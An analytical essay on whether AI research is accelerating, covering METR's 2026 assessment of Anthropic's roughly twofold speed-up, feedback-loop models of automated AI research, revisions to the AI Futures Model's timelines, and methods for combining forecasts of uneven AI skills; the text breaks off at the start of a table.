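Some evidence suggests that judgment improves along with other abilities. The models METR tests are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Wu and colleagues' scores for the specificity of the models' scientific proposals rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while their scores for how closely the proposals matched what scientists eventually did rose from 2.2 to 3.3. The rise in both scores suggests that the two abilities are related, and the smaller rise in the second suggests that they are not the same, though a point on one scale may not be worth a point on the other.

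The most likely explanation for agents' weaker research judgment is that it draws on the same general ability as coding, but models have had much less practice at it. Companies can't quickly grade a choice of research direction, and they rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If so, models should acquire judgment about small experiments, which they can practice thousands of times, before judgment about the largest training runs.

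Researchers could test this account with a short task. They would ask successive models, and human researchers, to rank the same list of proposed experiments by expected result, then run the experiments to check the rankings. If each new model improved at ranking about as much as it improved at coding, there would be little reason to treat judgment as separate from coding ability. If coding kept improving but the rankings became no more accurate, companies would have agents that could carry out almost any experiment but would still need people to choose which ones to run.

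## Whether AI progress is already speeding up despite the gaps

AI progress could speed up well before models acquire good research judgment, because agents that need people to choose the experiments can still make those people faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside evidence that this speedup has begun.

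### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also showed them scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, though not everything they might have wanted. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

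METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

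AI did not do this alone. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't examine that finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

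### How the index registers a speed-up

The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explainer on the method. Few models have scores on both the internal benchmarks and Epoch AI's public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

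To look for acceleration, analysts fit two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divide the second slope by the first. For example, if a company's best models gained 10 index points a year before October 2025 and 19 a year afterward, the ratio would be 1.9. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, meaning its best models' scores rose nearly twice as fast as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
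|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The range in the second row is wide partly because analysts have to estimate how hard each test is to build an index of this kind. The newest models get nearly all the older tests right, so their scores depend on the hardest tests, which few other models have done well on. If the analysts in the example set the difficulty of those tests five points too high, the newest model's true gain would be 14 points instead of 19, and the speed-up would be 1.4. If they set it five points too low, the speed-up would be 2.4.

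METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes this problem worse. On the index's logistic curve, a rise from 95% to 99% on a test counts for about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%. When scores are near the top, a few mislabeled answers can therefore shift a model's estimated capability considerably.

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record would be the better guide. Which explanation is right matters because a company that has gone from 1 to 1.4 is in a very different position from one that has gone from 1 to 1.9.

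The answer also depends on which models the analysts include. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models are harder to reconcile with that argument. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

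### Fast progress on an uneven set of skills

AECI consists mostly of tests with checkable answers, the kind of task on which models have improved fastest. If the index were a simple average and a tenth of its tests measured research judgment, it would rise 1.9 times as fast even if progress on judgment stayed at its old pace while progress on everything else doubled in speed. It would also rise 1.9 times as fast if progress on all the tests sped up by that factor, so the index alone doesn't show whether the gap between judgment and coding is growing.

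An index can accelerate even when none of the skills it covers does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, their combined growth rate rose toward Anthropic's, though neither company had to grow faster. Benchmarks might behave the same way. If older tests of many skills saturate and most of the new ones cover programming, the index would gradually come to track programming, which was improving faster all along. No public evidence shows that this happened to AECI, but the redactions make it hard to rule out.

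METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and calls the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. Others tend to omit this limit when they repeat the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarizes the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The finding still counts against the strong claim that AI research can't speed up much until AI can do all of it. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose. If METR is roughly right, Anthropic doubled its pace despite those gaps.

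The first doubling is the easiest, though. By the speed-up formula, AI that instantly does half of a job makes the whole job twice as fast. A second doubling requires AI to do three quarters of the original work, and a third requires seven eighths. We would therefore expect a twofold speed-up if AI had taken over coding and left judgment to people, so it would not be much evidence that AI was about to take over judgment too.

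The limited evidence on judgment is mixed. In METR's November tests, models were weaker at tasks that call for it. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Few benchmarks test this skill, so a model could improve at it without any index reflecting the change.

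### The feedback argument

A one-time doubling of the speed of AI progress would bring every AI milestone closer by a limited amount. The effect would be much larger if faster progress produced AI systems that were better at research, which would then speed up progress again. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson make the case that this could happen without any new chips.

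They start from the point where AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The automated researchers would then improve AI software, meaning everything except hardware: network designs, training methods, data and the programs that surround a model.

Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. To see which force is stronger, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain that improvement. For example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, a doubling of efficiency about every 15 months. If research effort in that field had doubled every 24 months (a hypothetical figure), each doubling of effort would have produced 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6 doublings of efficiency.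 This ratio is called the returns to research effort, or r. In the simplest model, the loop speeds up when r is above 1. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows.

They named two obstacles, a fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. Better thinking doesn't directly remove either one.

### Three links in the loop

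METR's assessment provides the first detailed data on this loop in operation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than previously thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward, even with a fixed amount of computing power. He reaches the second conclusion by dividing the loop into three links.

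Davidson now thinks better models increase research labor much more than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in useful research work.

The clearest public sign of that rise is that Anthropic's staff now produce about eight times as much code. In a July note, METR (2026) found that the implied speed-up in coding depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If the two are strong complements, researchers shift their time to other tasks as coding gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding became at least 23 times faster. If extra code is very useful in itself, a much smaller speed-up would explain the same rise.

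The two cases differ less in their effect on research as a whole. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time before AI. In the standard economic model of this choice, 23-fold faster coding makes researchers about 2.7 times as productive when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. When σ is 2, coding has to be only about five times faster, and researchers become about 2.9 times as productive. Both figures would be too high if the extra code is longer or less useful than handwritten code, as AI-written code plausibly is.

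**More research labor gives more research effort.** But research effort also depends on the computing power available for experiments, which is hard to increase. A company with 100,000 chips whose typical experiment takes 1,000 chips for a week can run 100 such experiments a week, whether its staff have 100 ideas waiting or 10,000. The number of chips it can get depends on factory output and its budget, and neither grows just because its researchers work faster. In time, a company with better models earns more and buys more chips, but this is slower than adding copies of an AI researcher.

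Labor can make up for some of the shortage. Better researchers choose their 100 experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and find small tests that predict the results of large ones. How much of the shortage labor can make up for depends on σ between labor and chips. The table shows how much faster research gets when labor grows and the number of chips stays fixed, if the two are equally important at the start.

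| Growth in research labor | Labor can't replace chips (σ = 0) | Partly (σ = 0.5) | More easily (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 |

The strong bottleneck view, which Davidson says he has seen economists endorse, holds that if one input grows faster and the other does not, the slower one limits the pace of progress. METR found that progress had sped up although the growth of training compute had not. Davidson concludes that the evidence rules out the strong view.

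It doesn't distinguish between the other two columns. With labor only a few times larger than before, both predict a modest speed-up, and they diverge only after labor has grown enormously. Davidson thinks that limits from computing power may still appear "a bit later on", which he has always considered the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. METR's numbers are too rough to show which column is right. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 times its old rate to 2 times, a gain of about 1.7, labor would have had to grow about 2.8-fold in the last column and fivefold in the middle one. The estimate from code output fits the last column better. But if AI's contribution were 1.5, well within METR's uncertainty, a threefold rise in labor would fit the middle column, where no amount of labor can more than double the pace.

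The evidence about computing power also has a gap. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and safety work before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the company moved some chips into capabilities research, which would make labor look more effective than it was.

Eth and Davidson argue that software improvements ease this limit because they also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same 100,000 chips can run 200 of last year's experiments a week, and a three-month training run takes six weeks. This works as long as small or old-fashioned experiments remain informative. Davidson says they might not, because some algorithms may prove useful only at a larger scale than anyone has yet trained at. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might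 rarely reach the scale needed to discover the next such algorithm. He counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as some evidence against this worry.

**More research effort gives better models.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance because reinforcement learning turned out to work very well. Each doubling of effort therefore produced more progress than Davidson had expected, so he now considers this link slightly stronger. He observes that the first and third links trade off. Anyone who accepts that progress is faster, but doubts that AI labor caused it, has to believe that research effort produces more progress than they had thought.

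The loop accelerates only if one doubling of software efficiency, carried through all three links, produces more than one further doubling. Suppose twice the efficiency gives twice the labor, and the third link has a strength of 1.6, as in the image-recognition example. If each doubling of labor gave a full doubling of effort, the loop would return 1.6 doublings. With chips fixed and σ at 1, each doubling of labor gives only half a doubling of effort, and the loop returns 0.8. Progress would still be faster than before AI joined in, but it would slow down from there. If each doubling of labor gave 0.7 of a doubling of effort, the loop would return 1.12 and accelerate. Small differences in how well labor replaces chips therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and Davidson says the matter "still could go either way".

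He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if it does not keep accelerating, and he does not think the world could handle that pace.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

AI progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI labor. Epoch AI found that it accelerated in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies were using more reinforcement learning. A company gets unusually quick gains when it first spends heavily on a new method, and those gains shrink once the method takes up a large part of its budget.

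*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after an earlier update to METR's measurements, applied this reasoning to the length of tasks models can handle. These time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and the essay predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

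That figure is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning was about to run out, but it also gives no sign that horizons are now growing twice as fast as they were when the essay appeared. The two estimates use different sets of tasks and may cover overlapping periods, and METR assesses that public models trail internal ones, so an acceleration since October 2025 could be partly hidden. Still, a skeptic may fairly ask why such a doubling barely appears in METR's best-known measure.

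METR acknowledges much of this, saying the true acceleration could be lower because, among other reasons, factors unrelated to AI may have contributed and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. The 80% figure is a judgment formed after weeks inside the company, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

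### Evidence that Anthropic chose and redacted

Most of the data came from Anthropic, which supplied most of the index's benchmarks and the staff who answered METR's questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little information because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low.

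The October assessment has a different weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the material could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

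Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public index does. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their findings. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

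Anthropic also has conflicting incentives. It benefits commercially if investors believe that its research is accelerating, and it was preparing to list its shares at the time. But its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold, which gives it a reason to report less acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

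METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has now been crossed, based on the policy's two conditions. Overall progress must run, or seem about to run, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than more chips. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, so she is interpreting the public text. The policy's baseline is also the *fastest* earlier rate, which may be higher than the average METR used, so a true speed-up of 1.9 might not meet the policy's test.

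Forecasters have nonetheless shortened their timelines because of the assessment, and Cotra notes that simple extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. More disclosure would help show whether it does. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. Chan, Padarath and their colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on matters such as how companies distribute their computing power, and that companies record how researchers spend their time. These time records would bear directly on uneven capability. If Anthropic's researchers spend more of each week choosing experiments and interpreting results as their agents improve, judgment is becoming the bottleneck, whereas spending less would mean the agents are taking over that work too.

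## How to put unevenness into a forecast

METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. To turn that estimate into a date for transformative AI, a forecaster also has to assume how quickly AI's weaker skills will improve. The most detailed public attempt to do this is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model that covers the path from automated coding to superintelligence. The project has revised its forecasts three times in 2026.

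### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The model tracks two skills. Coding skill determines when the Automated Coder arrives, and research judgment, which the forecasters call research taste, determines how long AI then takes to become a Superhuman AI Researcher.

In December 2025 the model dated the Automated Coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a horizon long enough to replace a company's programmers. Stripped to its core, the calculation is:

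months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose models can do eight-hour tasks, and replacing programmers requires models that can do tasks lasting one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Task length then has to grow 250-fold, which is about eight doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that will take about 32 months.

The full model adjusts this in three ways. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI's help with research may bring it forward. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, replaced faster-than-exponential growth with a plain exponential and kept his other settings, his date moved five years later, to 2034.

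The length of the second step depends on how much automated coding speeds up research while experiments still need chips, how good AI's judgment is by then, and how quickly that judgment improves. The forecasters estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. They therefore assume that judgment will improve at roughly the same pace as other abilities. If it improves more slowly because companies can't grade it, the second step will take longer than the model's median estimate.

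The model barely covers skills outside research, and it has no separate trend lines for office errands or lasting memory. It does include a later milestone for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the forecasters describe the conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

### Three revisions in a year

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. METR had published a new version of its trend, and newly tested models had kept up its fast pace. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the horizon he thought the milestone required, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. By the simple formula, that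 cut moves his date about six months earlier, so perhaps a third of his revision rested on his impression of one model.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the model's main anchor. They had come to think that time horizon had huge weaknesses for this purpose, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time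 of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as the milestone approaches, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's own median is earlier.

The uplift method measures real work, but the measurements are poor. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's experiment with developers, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With his other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 would put the Automated Coder in April 2030, and one of 4 would put it in September 2027.

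Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from uplift, time horizon and AI companies' revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs for all three. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

The largest revision came on November 10, five days after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August, his median for the Automated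 Coder, an *earlier* milestone, was January 2030.

Simple extrapolations gave July or September 2027 from a straight-line projection of research judgment, late 2027 from a chart of the share of its research that Anthropic had automated, and mid-2028 from staff members' own estimates of how much AI helped. The forecasters also ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those histories was February 2027.

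That February date depends on the assumption that AI already had the judgment of a median human researcher in September 2026, as it did in the typical history that survived the filter. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans at research judgment on tasks with checkable answers, but in METR's tests, models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. The filter also takes METR's central estimate as exact. At the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the same split between AI and other causes gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 instead of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly, say it may contain modeling errors, and reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier model had been wrong.

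Others have shortened their forecasts by less. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and thinks they should have updated months earlier on what AI companies were already reporting. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had previously taken companies' spending on training tasks as a sign that lasting learning was not close.

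### What the time-horizon trend leaves out

The model still depends partly on time horizons, as do many other forecasts. METR chose tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of the work at which models are weak. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges: the tasks seldom penalize a single mistake, involve no other agents, and take place in settings that change only when the model acts. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about today's models, but the comparison is worth repeating with newer ones.

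Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human times that define the scale. METR had only about three successful attempts per task and paid people by the hour, which rewards working slowly, although it offered bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. If a company's programmers are that much faster on all their tasks, and the required horizon is measured in their time, the Automated Coder arrives 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later, a delay of about 8 to 15 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling.

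People often reply that a uniform error changes the horizons but not their growth rate. Witkin answers that the error is probably not uniform, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, growth has been slower than it appears on the graph. But Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that METR seemed to have used more skilled people on the longer tasks. With average people, those tasks would have taken longer and growth would look faster.

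ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility in the November reanalysis, because METR had not released the data on who did which task. The doubling time was stable in every variation that could be tested. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the doubling time holds, that increase brings a forecast forward by two months at most, and even a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would shift the date by only about four months.

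Mistakes about the shape of the trend matter more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable curves that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. The choice between exponential growth and something faster, which moved Kokotajlo's date by five years, therefore rests mostly on theory. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that the time-horizon scale is itself uneven. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line fitted to the years when models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range partly reflects this easier progress.

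The forecasting model also relies on 80% horizons, which are less certain than the 50% ones. METR fits a curve with only two parameters to each AI model's results, as it explained in a January note (METR, 2026), so the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. An AI model that improves at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

Long tasks are scarce too. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Within weeks the newest models had nearly exhausted the larger set, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and that by March Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,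 a spread of more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, METR's data could not place the model on the trend to within a year.

### Combining the dates of several skills

A forecaster who doesn't trust a single trend can list the skills that AI still needs and estimate a date for each. Combining those dates takes some care. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI will acquire each missing skill at some moment between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031, with every moment equally likely. The median date for each skill is then the start of 2029.

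If a milestone needs n skills and their dates are independent, the chance that all have arrived is the product of the separate chances. When a fraction F of the four years has passed, that chance is Fⁿ, and the median date comes when:

Fⁿ = 0.5

For two skills, F is about 0.71, which is 2.8 years into the period, or October 2029.

| What the milestone needs | Median date | Chance by the start of 2028 | Chance by the start of 2030 |
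|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, or several that arrive together | 2029.0 | 25% | 75% |
| Two independent skills | 2029.8 | 6% | 56% |
| Five independent skills | 2030.5 | 0.1% | 24% |
| Either of two independent routes | 2028.2 | 44% | 94% |

The forecast for each skill is the same in every row, yet the medians span more than two years. The probabilities of early arrival differ even more. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI requires five independent skills can nearly rule out 2027, while one who thinks either of two routes would be enough gives it almost even odds.

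The number of weaknesses therefore matters less than whether they share a cause. If one method for lasting learning would fix five weaknesses at once, they count as one skill. A forecaster who thinks the five are equally likely to share a cause or to be independent gets a median of 2030.0. The AI Futures Model links how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at judgment, so it falls somewhere between the first two rows.

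A skill that has a workaround is only one of several routes to a milestone. Kokotajlo considers lasting learning and data efficiency the most plausible limits of current methods, but he is not sure that automating AI research requires either. Very large numbers of deployed agents could make up for slow learning, and companies could update a model's weights often. Cheap experiments might also replace good judgment. If a milestone needs coding plus either judgment or cheap experiments, and all three follow the illustrative dates, the median is 2029.4 instead of 2029.8.

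The delay also grows with the forecaster's uncertainty about when each skill will arrive, because requiring several skills postpones a milestone only if one of them might come late. If each skill were certain to arrive within six months of the start of 2029, requiring five independent skills would delay the median forecast by less than five months.

### Counting each gap once

Extrapolating a trend and then adding two years because models can't learn from experience usually counts that weakness twice. Models already lacked lasting memory when METR measured their time horizons and when engineers reported how much AI sped up their work. The trend therefore reflects how fast AI improved despite its gaps, and how quickly companies fixed some of them. A further delay is justified only if there is a reason to expect the gaps to matter more than they did in the past.

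One such reason is Amdahl's law, because the part of the work that AI can't do may have been too small to show up in the trend so far. Suppose AI can't do a tenth of a company's coding. That tenth takes up a fifth of the engineers' time at an uplift of 2, when few people would notice it in the trend, and half their time at an uplift of 5. The uplift can never pass 10 while the gap remains, so the company would not reach Kokotajlo's threshold of 20, even if its early numbers looked exponential.

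The AI Futures Model has a setting that determines whether AI takes over coding tasks nearly all at once or leaves a long tail of tasks that it masters much later. The forecasters assume that the tail eventually ends, because they find it unrealistic that people would always be better than AI at some important part of coding.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, considers the same question in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. He thinks "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether an AI reasons soundly and does what its users intend, could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. He notes that the uplift trend should already include this weakness, since it has held uplift down so far. But the trend could slow later if these abilities improve more slowly than technical skill and technical skill can't make up for them. He lowered his probability of an Automated Coder by 2035 from nearly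 90% to 80% rather than adding a fixed delay, partly to allow for problems he hasn't thought of.

A trend can also miss a skill. METR's horizons come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so they contain little information about how slowly research judgment improves, and a forecaster can reasonably add a separate estimate for it. Lifland makes a similar adjustment for training data. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and he lengthens his forecast somewhat because data may be harder to get.

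The gap between benchmarks and real work is especially easy to count twice. The *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, used two methods. In the first, it estimated when AI would saturate a research engineering benchmark, and separately how long it would then take to get to real tasks at the best company. In the second, it extended the time-horizon trend, so any allowance for the gap is hidden in the choice of required horizon. At Ramez Naam's ratio of 133 between benchmark and real-work horizons for OpenAI, a benchmark horizon of one working year would correspond to about 15 hours of real work. A forecaster who chose one year because benchmarks overstate real-world ability would count the gap twice by adding two more years for it.

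The same mistake can make a forecast too early. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the recent trend includes that boost, and a model that adds it again counts it twice. The AI Futures Project found this error in its own model, which had treated today's pace as the pace people would have managed without AI, and corrected it in August.

### Forecasting without a single trend

For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what keeps current AI systems from automating most cognitive labor. The experts and the institute identified eight limitations, including poor performance on tasks that are hard to verify, unreliability, weak learning on the job and a lack of original insight. For several of these, the institute names evidence that would show progress, such as AI winning an essay prize with human judges or a top journal accepting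 papers written by AI.

The institute gives no dates for overcoming the limitations. A reader who assigned a date to each and treated all eight as independent would get a very late forecast, probably too late, because several of the limitations overlap. For example, an agent that learned on the job would make fewer of the small errors that compound over long tasks. The list may also leave out obstacles that skeptics would name, because most of the people interviewed thought that larger versions of today's language models could be enough.

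Interviews also become outdated quickly. The institute cited a doubling time of seven months and projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. The same extrapolation from METR's November figure of 27 hours, using its doubling time of 3.6 months, reaches a month of work (about 167 hours) around September 2027.

RAND, an American policy research organization, reviewed forecasting methods in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates, but that the field has almost no resolved forecasts by which to judge its methods.

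Definitions explain part of the disagreement between forecasts. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. But people with similar training who work in the same organization and use the same data also reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of scenarios and to decide in advance which events would make them reassess.

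Toner would forecast the order in which capabilities arrive. She worries that people see a solid trend, extend it to its endpoint and assume that the path there hardly matters, a habit that Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, described in a group chat. In the illustrative example with five independent skills, the first arrives on average in late 2027 and the last in the spring of 2030. AI would have some of the skills but not others for more than two and a half years, and the five could arrive in 120 different orders.

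The order in which capabilities arrive has practical consequences. Toner argues that if progress stays uneven, people who want to use AI to defend against cyberattacks or pandemics should advance that work now, because they can't count on general improvement in AI to deliver it in time. A single median date would give them no reason to hurry on one application over another. But her approach is harder to score, because forecasters have to define each capability precisely enough for others to tell when it has arrived.

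The AI Futures Project has a partial answer to the scoring problem. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities the scenario predicted had moved at about 65% of the expected pace on average, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Progress was uneven across those quantities. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on a coding benchmark and AI's contribution to research ran behind. By November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Much of that change came from new evidence about Anthropic, so a forecaster who had scaled every date by one overall pace would have missed it.

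### Evidence that should move a forecast

The most useful observations concern skills that existing trends measure badly, because news that merely continues a trend is already in the forecast.

| What to watch | Shorten the forecast if | Lengthen the forecast if |
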